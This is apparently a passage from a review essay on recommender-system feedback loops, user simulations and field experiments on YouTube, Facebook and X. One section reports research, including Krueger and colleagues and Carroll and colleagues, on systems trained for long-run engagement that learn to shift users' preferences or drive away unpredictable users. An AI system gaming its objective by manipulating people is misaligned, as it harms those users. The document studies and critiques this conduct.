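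The replication is less independent than the number of trials suggests. The original paper left several details open, such as whether a new item that a user ignored could be shown again. It also gives the length of a run as 1,000 steps, though its two training schedules add up to 100, which Lucherini and colleagues used. They report that such details mattered, and that they tried many versions before choosing the one whose results were closest to the original. The replication therefore shows that the finding is reproducible under one reasonable reading of the method, but not that it holds under the others. It would be useful to know how many of those failed.

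Lucherini and colleagues then added content creators who make more of whatever users picked from them at the previous step. Each creator began by making all kinds of items and ended up making a narrow range. This happened under every recommender, including the random one, but the narrowing was greater under the popularity and social rankings. Creators who respond to users' choices evidently form a separate feedback loop, even without a trained model.

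They also conclude that users became more alike as creators narrowed, but their measurement seems to show the opposite. The average distance between the items that two users had consumed rose, which would normally mean that users had grown less alike.

### When each click raises the next one's chances

Unlike Chaney and colleagues, who held users' tastes fixed, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let tastes change in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* and asked when a user's interest in an item would drift without limit. They write μ for this interest, which can be any positive or negative number, and prove two results about an item that the recommender never stops showing.

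- Interest is *weakly degenerate* if it strays as far as one likes from its starting point at some time or other, even if it keeps coming back. For this it is enough that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling when it is below.
- Interest is *strongly degenerate* if it goes off towards plus or minus infinity and stays away. This follows if, in addition, single steps have a maximum size, and the average step is upwards by at least a fixed amount when interest is very high and downwards by at least a fixed amount when it is very low.

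In their simulation, a user clicks with probability φ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50 per cent at μ = 0. A click adds a fixed amount δ to the interest, and a showing without a click subtracts δ. The average change per showing is therefore:

δ × (2φ(μ) − 1)

With δ = 0.01 and a starting interest of 1, the chance of a click is 73 per cent and interest rises by about 0.005 per showing. After 100 showings, interest is about 1.55 on average and the chance of a click is about 82 per cent. If interest starts at −1, it falls to about −1.55 on average over the same number of showings. Zero is a tipping point, and the user's early clicks determine which side of it an item ends up on.

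Jiang and colleagues say that interest in every item in their simulation goes to infinity, but their formula doesn't support this. They drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items δ is negative, and a click makes the user less interested. On average, interest in those items then moves back towards zero, whether it is positive or negative. At δ = −0.01, it would spend about 95 per cent of the time within 0.2 of zero. Such an item still counts as weakly degenerate, because over unlimited time interest will eventually move far from zero, however unlikely that is at any moment. The weak theorem needs only mild conditions, but it also covers people who get bored, so the strong theorem matters more.

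Jiang and colleagues compared an "oracle" that always knows the user's current interest with two learning methods that sometimes try uncertain items, and with random choice. The oracle drove interest to extremes faster than all of these, and only a version that also knew each item's δ was faster. Random recommendations also drove interest to extremes, but very slowly. Trying uncertain items can speed up this process, because it helps the system find the items whose appeal grows fastest. To counter it, the researchers suggest continually adding new items in step with use, so that the system can limit how often it shows any one of them.

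Here the oracle's estimate of users' tastes is exact at every step, but the tastes themselves change, whereas in the film example the truth stayed fixed and the estimate moved away from it. More accurate data would therefore not help. Whether real people's tastes change this way is a separate empirical question. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that Jiang and colleagues treat users and items as independent, whereas collaborative filtering uses one person's choices to predict another's. Their model therefore can't reproduce the convergence that Chaney and colleagues found.

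### Does each shopper get more variety while the market gets less?

Later simulations start from records of real users. Krauth and colleagues cite one, published by Mansoury and co-authors in 2020, for the finding that recommenders tend to amplify bias as they collect more data. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) adapts part of that simulation's model of how users choose.

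One simulation used the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 American volunteers and treated 1,561 product categories, such as coffee or vitamins, as the items. On each simulated day, the same people shopped and bought the same number of things as in the data. For each purchase, the shopper took something from a recommended list of 20 with probability η, the adoption rate. Otherwise the shopper chose from a set of bestsellers (40 per cent), items they had bought before (40 per cent) and unfamiliar items picked at random (20 per cent). The recommenders retrained every month for two years.

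Barlacchi and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, the same statistic that Semsar and colleagues applied to patrols. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, the Gini coefficient of an individual's purchases fell by between 11 and 35 per cent, depending on the recommender, which means each person's shopping became more even. But most recommenders reduced diversity across the market as a whole, by as much as 28 per cent. This combination is sometimes called the diversity paradox. Barlacchi and colleagues note that it had also appeared in a controlled experiment on a real retail site.

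Whether shoppers' baskets became more or less similar depended on the recommender. LightGCN, which had the sharpest concentration, recommended only the 20 most popular categories and made baskets 110 per cent more similar. NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven recommenders, made baskets 33 per cent less similar and left the market about as diverse as before.

The individual Gini coefficient measures how evenly a person's purchases are spread across only the categories they have bought from. Someone who buys coffee five times and vitamins five times scores 0, the most diverse result possible. Someone who buys coffee ten times and from ten other categories once each scores 0.41, and so counts as less diverse despite buying from 11 categories instead of two.

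Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, repeated the exercise with eight recommenders on Amazon data and on listening records from the music site Last.fm. Individual consumption was again more even at high adoption rates, clearly on Last.fm but only mildly on Amazon. Within each simulation, however, it became steadily less even month by month under all eight recommenders. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is "illusory".

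I doubt that conclusion. The decline appears at every adoption rate tested, including zero. Shoppers with an adoption rate of zero never take a recommendation, so the recommender can't be narrowing their shopping. The rule for unaided choice is a more likely cause, because past purchases and bestsellers make up 80 per cent of the options, and anything a shopper buys becomes an option again. Isolating the effect of recommendations requires comparing people who follow them with people who don't at the same date. In that comparison, which the 2026 paper dismisses as static, recommendations made individual consumption more even.

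The market-wide results are more reliable. On the Amazon data, the market's Gini coefficient under a recommender called SpectralCF was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. Coffee purchases were 36 per cent higher at 80 per cent adoption than at 20 per cent, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86 per cent lower. On Last.fm the changes were small, and the most popular music gained plays from its existing listeners but hardly any new listeners. In both datasets concentration grew more slowly over the months and seemed to be approaching a ceiling rather than running away.

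### Is the loop to blame?

Neither paper separates the effect of retraining from the effect of having a recommender at all. Both vary how often people follow recommendations, but neither includes a recommender that trains once and then stays fixed. The 2025 paper leaves retraining frequency to future work.

The 2026 paper suggests that some of the concentration was present from the start. Before the simulation began, the researchers measured how much of the catalogue each recommender covered. On the Amazon data, SpectralCF covered 1.7 per cent, or about 25 of 1,448 categories. The next two lowest covered 4 and 7 per cent. These three recommenders later produced the steepest concentration and the most similar shoppers. A recommender that covers so few categories will concentrate demand on them even if it is never retrained.

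To test this, Krauth and colleagues ran the same matrix-factorisation model twice in the same simulated world. One copy learned from users' responses to its own recommendations, as usual. The other also made recommendations, but learned only from responses to items the researchers had drawn at random. Both copies had the same built-in tendencies, so any difference between them comes from the feedback loop.

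They compared two copies of a recommender, one with a feedback loop and one that learned from random data, in two simulated worlds. In the first, built from real film ratings in the MovieLens dataset, the copy with the loop made users' recommendations more alike, as expected. In the second, designed by Chaney and colleagues, the copy that learned from random data made them more alike.

Krauth and colleagues infer that the model's bias and the amount of data can matter more than the loop. Matrix factorisation describes each person by a few hidden tastes, so it makes people's recommendations more alike even when earlier recommendations haven't distorted its data. A model that predicts everyone's tastes more accurately might also recommend the same widely liked items to all of them, while a model stuck in its own loop steers different people towards different items by accident. This second explanation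 is my guess, and nobody seems to have tested it.

The reversal undermines the usual reading of Chaney and colleagues' study, which treats more convergence than under an ideal system as itself evidence of a feedback loop. The ideal system knows every user's true utility, and a model can fall short of that for many reasons. The reversal doesn't refute the study outright, because Chaney and colleagues compared what similar users consumed, while Krauth and colleagues compared the lists that all pairs of users received.

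The feedback loop did harm in both worlds. In most comparisons, the copy that learned from random data predicted users' ratings more accurately, including in the world where it made recommendations more alike. Similarity between users is an unreliable sign of a feedback loop, and prediction error on items the system didn't choose is a better one.

### Which results depend on how simulated users choose?

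Each simulation needs a rule for what people do when they see a list, and much of what comes out follows from that rule.

| Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The log has little information about items that the system didn't show | Only that people mostly pick from what they see |
| Users become more alike under repeated training | A strong preference for the top of the list, and the simulated world (it reversed in one comparison) |
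| Interest in an item grows without limit | Each click raising interest by the same amount, however many came before |
| Individual shopping becomes less even over time | Shoppers drawing on bestsellers and their own past purchases |
| Demand concentrates on fewer items | Frequent use of recommendations, and a recommender that favours popular items |

Only the first row holds under almost any rule. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which changing only the model of user behaviour significantly altered the predicted diversity. They acknowledge that the shoppers in their own model ignore price and brand.

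The most important difference between the simulations is probably how they treat boredom. Chaney and colleagues never let a user pick an item twice, so no user can get stuck on a favourite. Barlacchi and colleagues let shoppers buy the same thing every week, which is realistic for coffee but much less so for electrical outlets. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the sign of δ determines whether a user gets bored of each item. Boredom makes a recommender's feedback loop dampening, as deterrence does for patrols, so leaving it out of a simulation makes amplification more likely.

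### How this compares with patrols

Predictive policing systems and recommenders get data only on the places or items they select. Because each selects only a short ranked list, a small difference in score determines whether a place or item is included at all. Recommenders also use clicks as a proxy for interest, much as predictive policing uses recorded incidents as a proxy for crime.

The largest difference is that victims phone the police whether or not patrols are nearby, whereas viewers don't tell a video site about films they would have enjoyed but weren't shown. The closest equivalents are searches, links from friends and visits to other parts of the site, which simulations include as unaided choices. These correct the record less than emergency calls do. Suppose that in the film example 100 of the 1,000 weekly visitors ignore the home page and find a film themselves, half choosing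 A and half B. B's estimate then levels off near 5 per cent instead of sinking to zero, but A's is about 50 per cent, so A keeps the home page. In the urn model, reports corrected the patrol split because the department shared out its patrols in proportion, but a site that always shows the leading film gets no such correction.

Recommenders can run experiments more easily than police departments can. To learn about a neglected neighbourhood, a department has to move officers from somewhere else, and the neighbourhood's residents may not welcome them. The site in the example could show B to 10 of its 1,000 visitors each week. After ten weeks it would have 100 showings and could estimate B's appeal with a standard error of five percentage points, which is easily enough to tell 50 per cent from 2 per cent. The 100 people who saw B would like it just as much as the film it replaced. On a platform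 with a million visitors a week, the same 1 per cent would give 10,000 showings in the first week. A large platform could find this kind of error in days, so it has less excuse than a police department for letting the error persist.

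## Do recommender systems change what people prefer?

Researchers have to study real platforms to find out whether recommender systems change users' tastes, because in simulations such as those of Chaney and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues, they decide whether tastes can change.

### Three explanations for a click

A click may reflect a preference the user had before the site showed them anything. It may reflect exposure, meaning the user clicked because the item was on the screen or near the top of it. Or it may reflect a preference that earlier recommendations changed.

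Even separating people's existing preferences from the effects of exposure takes some care. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes shoppers who go to Amazon for winter gloves, see a hat among the recommendations and click on it. Analysts who counted such clicks had credited recommenders with roughly 10 to 30 per cent of site activity and revenue. But someone buying gloves may have searched for a hat anyway, so the count probably overstates what the recommender caused.

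Changed preferences are harder to detect, because a log can look the same whether or not they occurred. Suppose a video site has this record of one user, Ana:

| Week | Political videos shown | Position on the page | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Bottom | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | Top | 12 |

Ana's taste may have stayed the same. She may click on 60 per cent of the political videos she notices, but notice only a third of those at the bottom and all of those at the top. She would then click on 4 of 20 when they are at the bottom in the first week, and 12 of 20 when they are at the top in the tenth. But if she notices every video wherever it is, the same clicks would mean her interest rose from 20 per cent to 60 per cent.

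The site could find out whether her taste has changed by putting some political videos at the bottom of the page again in week 10. If her taste is the same, she will click on one in five of them, and if it has changed, on three in five. A change wouldn't show whether the cause was the site's recommendations or an upcoming election. To find that out, the site would need to compare her with similar users to whom it had not recommended political videos in the meantime.

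Stoecker and colleagues mainly review repairs for distorted training data, so these repairs would help with Ana's log only if her taste had stayed the same.

### What a system gains by changing its users

Some recommenders, which researchers call myopic, are trained to maximise only the next click. Others are trained with reinforcement learning to maximise their total reward over a long series of actions. The theoretical concern is mostly about the second type.

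Suppose a user clicks on 50 per cent of varied posts and 40 per cent of angry political ones, but after seeing 20 angry posts clicks on 70 per cent of them. A myopic system, which shows whichever post is likeliest to get the next click, always shows the varied posts and gets 50 clicks from 100 showings. A system trained to maximize total clicks can get 20 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.7 = 64 by showing only angry posts. Nobody has to program it to change people. Changing the user's taste raises the total because every click counts equally, including those that come from the new taste.

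*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same problem for a system judged on how accurately it predicts clicks. Such a system can raise its accuracy by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. If it predicts clicks correctly 90 per cent of the time for half its users and 50 per cent for the other half, its accuracy is 70 per cent. If the less predictable half get annoyed and leave, its accuracy rises to 90 per cent, although its predictions for the remaining users are no better.

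Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it receives. Such a shift isn't always bad. When a collision alarm works well, the driver brakes and the predicted collision doesn't happen.

### When does a learning algorithm take the opportunity?

A system that could gain from changing its users won't necessarily learn to do so. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and built two very small tests to see when incentives stay hidden.

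In one test, a program has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The bad guess increases the program's error now but reduces it by more later. A program meant only to predict should ignore that later gain.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the program plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

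| | Program defects now | Program cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the program to maximize only the current reward, so it should always defect.

Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning models that trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often failed both tests, even though every copy still learned only from its immediate reward, because the selection step favoured copies that happened to give up some immediate reward for more later.

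This can go wrong even without a tuning step. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of the five runs the paper shows. It seldom changes its policy, so a step on which it cooperates usually follows another cooperative step, and it therefore overestimates the value of cooperating.

A platform does something similar to population-based training when it runs several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement. Even if its engineers trained each version only to predict the next click, the month-long comparison favors versions that make users click more later. This is an inference from Krueger and colleagues' result, since they didn't test a real platform.

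In a toy model of a news site, showing a type of article at the top raised users' interest in it, and users came back more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user.

The users on this site would have changed under any recommender, because the researchers designed them to. The experiment shows only that the tuning method increased the change, and only for recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy. As a remedy, they proposed rotating the copies through different environments, so that no copy benefited from its own earlier effects. This worked well in the two small tests but not on the toy news site, which is the case that resembles a recommender.

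### Simulated users with movable tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated how a recommender that optimizes long-run engagement would affect users whose tastes can change. They represented each user's taste and each item as a direction on a circle. Engagement was high when the chosen item pointed the same way as the user's taste. All users started near 130 degrees. Users with tastes around 80 or 270 degrees chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users' tastes drifted towards those that would be easiest to satisfy, given what they expected to see.

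The researchers then measured each recommender's engagement separately according to the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They called the change in tastes under random recommendations the natural shift.

| Recommender | Scored by current tastes | Scored by starting tastes | Scored by natural tastes |
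|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system trained for long-run engagement got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one, which was trained on the next click. But the items its users ended up choosing had no value to them by the tastes they started with. The myopic system also changed users' preferences, though by less, so a platform can't avoid the problem just by training on the next click.

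Adding the two other scores to the training objective kept tastes much closer to both standards. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but in their figures engagement fell by 30 per cent (from 7.49 to 5.28), which few companies would readily accept.

Real platforms can't observe users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from the lists users saw and the items they chose. The model ranked the long-run systems correctly, with the penalised one ahead. But it overrated the unpenalised system, which was the most manipulative, giving it a score of 1.28 by starting tastes when the true score was −0.08. The method also needs an assumption about how people choose from a list. In Ana's case this is uncertain, because the answer depends on how often she notices videos at the bottom of the page.

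Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their simulation so that the recommender would benefit from changing users' preferences. The simulation shows that this incentive can produce large shifts, but not that any existing platform has produced them.

### Bots that copied real YouTube users

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate exposure from preference on a working site in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, which covered October 2021 to December 2022. Of these histories, 32 came from centrist viewers and 93 from viewers of far-right channels.

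For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed rules:

- take the first video in the sidebar
- take a random one of the top 30 in the sidebar
- take a random one of the top 15 on the homepage

With repeats, this came to 1,304 runs and more than 640,000 minutes of viewing.

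The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the person had watched. The gap was small for centrist viewers (effect size below 0.2) and grew with the amount of far-right content in the history. In the paper's regression for the bot that followed the sidebar's first video, the gap has a baseline of 0.029 on the partisanship scale, and each far-right video among the first 60 adds about 0.003. Someone with 40 such videos would therefore have a gap about five times the baseline, before adjusting for the rest of their history.

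A second experiment measured how quickly the site adapts. After a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right content practically vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, no matter how long the bot's watch history was. It lasted longer on the homepage, and longest for bots with a long history.

These results are good evidence that YouTube's recommendations alone would not have produced these people's viewing in 2022. They are much weaker evidence about whether YouTube had changed what people prefer, partly because bots have no preferences to change. In addition, a person's preference is measured as the gap between what they watched and what the rule-following bot watched, and people had already used the site for years when they made those choices. If recommendations had made someone more partisan in 2018, that change would be counted as the person's own preference.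 Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

### Half an hour of slanted recommendations

To test whether recommendations change people, researchers have to randomise what people see and then ask them. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, did this on an imitation of YouTube that offered real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. (Chaney and Stewart, two of the three authors of the earlier simulation of homogenisation, are on this team too.)

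In three of the four experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For half of them, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The others got two from each side. Participants answered questions about their opinions a week before the session and immediately after it. The average session lasted 23 minutes. The four experiments recruited 8,883 people. The analysis of the first three included 6,044 of their 7,851 recruits, after excluding those who took part twice or didn't engage.

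Compared with balanced lists, the slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Random clicking would have shifted the share by about 12 points, so exposure can explain the whole change.

Opinions, measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), hardly changed, and most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted lists made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

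One comparison comes close to measuring a change in preference for videos. Among moderates shown balanced lists, those who had first watched a conservative video were just as likely to choose liberal videos afterwards as those who had first watched a liberal one. Both groups chose from the same kind of list, so a difference in their choices would have reflected a difference in taste, which one video evidently wasn't enough to produce.

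The fourth experiment looked for "rabbit holes", sequences in which each video is more extreme than the last. Participants watched fixed sequences about the minimum wage, and those whose videos grew more extreme ended up with the same opinions as those whose videos didn't. Which side the videos took did modestly affect moderates' opinions, so the questions could detect a change.

### Changing feeds during the 2020 election

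Academics working with Meta ran larger and longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting users from the usual ranked feed to one with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Yet the researchers found no significant change in polarisation over up to three months.

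Another experiment changed which sources users saw instead of the order of posts. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that posts from like-minded sources make up most of what American adults see on Facebook. The researchers cut such posts by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw more posts from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of attitude changed detectably, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. A third experiment reduced reshared posts, and the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* sums up all three as having no effect on political attitudes.

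All these experiments took something away from people who had used ranked feeds for years. They show that removing the algorithm doesn't quickly reverse any effects it has had, but they don't show what those effects were. The next experiment suggests why introducing an algorithm and removing it can have different effects.

### Switching the algorithm on

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76 per cent had been using the ranked feed before the experiment.

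The table shows how far each switch moved people's answers, in percentage points, relative to similar users who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Give priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
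| Follow at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off is. With all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching on moved opinion by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.21), while switching off moved it by 0.02. The second estimate is precise enough to rule out an equal shift in the opposite direction, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be chance.

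Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (how much warmer they feel towards their own party than towards the other). The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to change.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1 against 14.6 per cent), more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. Users who moved to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off doesn't change which accounts a user follows, so those activists' posts would still appear in a chronological feed. The chronological feeds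 of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't.

The accounts people chose to follow are the best evidence in these experiments that a recommender changed which content they prefer and not only what they clicked. Following an account also completes the feedback loop, because the accounts a user follows determine much of what they see and respond to afterwards. However, this evidence is thin. Only about 280 people in each group shared their account lists, so the 3.7-point difference in following conservatives comes to about ten people.

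The asymmetry may also have arisen because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who had kept the default. They were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news, and they may have reacted differently to the same posts. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that personality could still account for part of it. The effects also came mostly from Republicans and independents, and they may not apply to platforms with a different algorithm and owner from X's in 2023.

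### Ranking by anger

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking chose with the latest posts from accounts the user followed. After reading the ranked posts, people felt better about their own political side and worse about the other. The researchers asked about each post separately, so they measured momentary reactions.

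An experiment during the 2024 election campaign looked for a more general change. According to Gauthier and colleagues, it used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. This did change affective polarisation. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an outside researcher suggests that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. That would reconcile the X result with the Facebook ones, but the researcher warns that the X experiment took place in the most heated phase of the campaign and measured only short-term effects.

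### What an experiment lasting weeks can rule out

The experiments are strong evidence against the claim that recommendations quickly radicalise people in general. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, for instance, the largest effect on conservatives consistent with the data is 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 16 per cent of participants moving one step on each question.

Liu and colleagues' experiments can't rule out a large effect on very few people. Far-right histories made up 1.1 per cent of the histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues collected. If recommendations moved only 1 per cent of people, by half the length of Liu and colleagues' scale, the average would change by 0.005. The smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect was larger, between 0.02 and 0.04.

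Slow effects are also easy to miss. The main estimate in the X experiment has a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations. An effect that grew by 0.01 standard deviations a week would have reached 0.07 by the end of the seven weeks, and more often than not it would not be detected in an experiment of that size. After a year at the same rate it would be 0.5, which is large. Nobody has shown that such effects keep growing, and they may well level off, but the null result is compatible with either.

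These experiments, however long they run, can't detect effects that act on everyone at once. Suppose politicians write angrier posts because the ranking rewards anger. People with a chronological feed follow the same politicians and read the same angry posts. Comparing the two groups then cancels out the effect, much as alternating the two patrol maps did in Los Angeles. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this objection to the Facebook and Instagram experiment. Gauthier and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people left Facebook altogether. Leaving it in 2018 reduced polarisation. But that design has the same limitation, because people who leave a platform still live among those who stay.

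Most of these experiments also measured political attitudes, while a recommender's training data come from what people choose to watch and read. Someone could develop a strong taste for gambling videos without changing their answers to a survey about the minimum wage. Apart from the account lists on X and the choices from balanced lists on the imitation YouTube, there is very little experimental evidence on such tastes.

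### Which preferences should count?

Even conclusive evidence that a recommender had changed someone's tastes would not show whether it had done harm. Suppose a music service plays jazz to a listener who has never cared for it, and after six months they like jazz best. The service now plays the wrong music if we judge it by the listener's earlier preferences, but it has improved if we judge it by the later ones. The same is true when a video service leads a viewer to love gambling videos, yet most people would want to treat the two cases differently.

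Engagement measures use people's later preferences by default, because they count whatever people click on now. Carroll and colleagues object that a system could completely replace a person's preferences and still score well, as long as the person stayed engaged.

Using the earlier preferences avoids that problem but treats every change as a fault, including the listener's discovery of jazz. Carroll and colleagues call this standard very crude, and they don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are. They instead use the natural shift, which is ideally how a person's tastes would develop if they could see everything available and choose freely. Since nobody can observe that, they substitute the tastes people would develop with random recommendations. This is easy to compute in a simulation, but it isn't obviously natural, because a stream of random videos is itself an unusual influence.

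A more basic objection is that people may have no fixed preferences to compare with. Carroll and colleagues cite an argument from psychology that people's actions create their preferences as well as reveal them. If so, Ana may have had no settled view of political videos before the site showed her any.

Krueger and colleagues avoid choosing a standard. They want to remove the system's incentive to change people without giving it an incentive to keep them the same, so that people can still change their minds because of good arguments or evidence. This is attractive, but it doesn't prevent accidental changes. The myopic recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation did not plan ahead, yet it still shifted its users' preferences far from where they started.

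Another option is to ask people whether they are glad to have changed. That would probably distinguish the jazz listener from many gamblers. But the recommendations have already shaped the person answering, and someone thoroughly won over would say yes. Asking beforehand avoids this problem, but a person who has never listened to jazz can't say much about wanting to like it.

For now, Carroll and colleagues hedge by adding up all three scores. The result doesn't depend much on the exact weights. In their simulation, the long-run system's total falls below the myopic system's once the other two scores get more than about a third of the weight of current engagement, and below the penalised system's at about a fifth. A designer who cares even moderately about earlier tastes would therefore reject the system with the highest engagement.

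The choice of standard also affects how to interpret the field studies. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than its users, but they treated what users watched in 2021 and 2022 as their preference. The recommendations may or may not have been moderating compared with what the same people wanted before they first used YouTube. YouTube's logs can't be used to check this because they have no record of people from before then.

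## Why can a system pass its validation and still go wrong?

Developers usually validate a system against records that the system or its predecessor may have shaped. The system can then keep passing the test while its estimates move further from the truth.

### A forecast that confirms itself

Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, police record only the incidents they discover, and past patrols have left A with 60 per cent of the records. Software forecasts that next month's records will split the same way. Because crime is equal, each district's share of new records equals its share of patrols.

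If the department also splits patrols 60 to 40, A produces 60 per cent of the new records and the forecast is exactly right. The forecast would also have been exactly right if A had started with 70 or 95 per cent.

Now suppose the department gives the busier district slightly more than its proportional share of patrols. If it raises odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, to the power 1.2, they become 1.63 to 1, so A gets 62 per cent of patrols. The software then refits to the new month's records, and the department applies the same rule again.

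| Month | Forecast of A's share of records | A's actual share of records | Forecast error, judged by records | Forecast error, judged by crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 61.9% | 1.9 points | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 61.9% | 64.2% | 2.3 points | 11.9 points |
| 4 | 66.8% | 69.9% | 3.0 points | 16.8 points |
| 6 | 73.3% | 77.0% | 3.8 points | 23.3 points |
| 8 | 81.0% | 85.1% | 4.1 points | 31.0 points |
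| 10 | 89.0% | 92.5% | 3.5 points | 39.0 points |

Every month, the forecast passes a test that allows an error of 5 points and correctly predicts which district will have more records. With 200 discoveries a month, chance alone moves the split by about 3 points, so a single month's error looks like noise.

An analyst who compared several months would notice that the forecasts for A are always too low. The obvious correction is to raise them, which would send A even more patrols.

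A rival model that correctly predicted a 50/50 split in crime would miss the first month's records by 12 percentage points and the tenth month's by 42. If the department tested both models against those records, it would reject the correct one. But if it had patrolled by the rival's forecast from the start, the records would have split 50/50 and the rival would have scored perfectly, so the test mostly measures which model the department has been using.

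After ten months, an exponent of 1.05 would bring A's share to 66 per cent, and an exponent of 0.8 would bring it back to 51. PredPol's top-20 list works like a very large exponent. But calls from victims would pull the split back, so the example fits drug offences much better than burglary.

### Testing recommenders on their own logs

Recommender engineers face the same problem when they hold back some logged ratings as test data, because the old recommender influenced which items people rated. To find out how misleading such a test is, researchers need ratings of items that neither the users nor a recommender chose. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) uses two datasets that include such ratings. In one, 5,400 users of Yahoo!'s music service each rated ten randomly chosen songs in addition to their ordinary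 ratings. In the other, 290 people in an imitation online shop each rated 24 coats they had chosen themselves and 16 picked at random.

They trained 104 models on the ordinary ratings, then scored each model on held-out ordinary ratings and on the random ones. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the items a user liked are nearer the top of the model's list. The table compares two of the models on the Yahoo! data. BPR is trained to rank rated items above unrated ones, and MF is a form of matrix factorisation.

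| Ratings used for the test | BPR | MF |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out ordinary ratings | 0.270 | 0.266 |
| The same, for the five most-rated songs (8% of ratings) | 0.622 | 0.330 |
| The same, for the other 995 songs (92% of ratings) | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| Ratings of random songs | 0.169 | 0.172 |

BPR does better than MF on the ordinary test because of five songs, but MF does slightly better on the random songs. In the MovieLens film ratings, a similar reversal between two models was due to four films out of 3,449.

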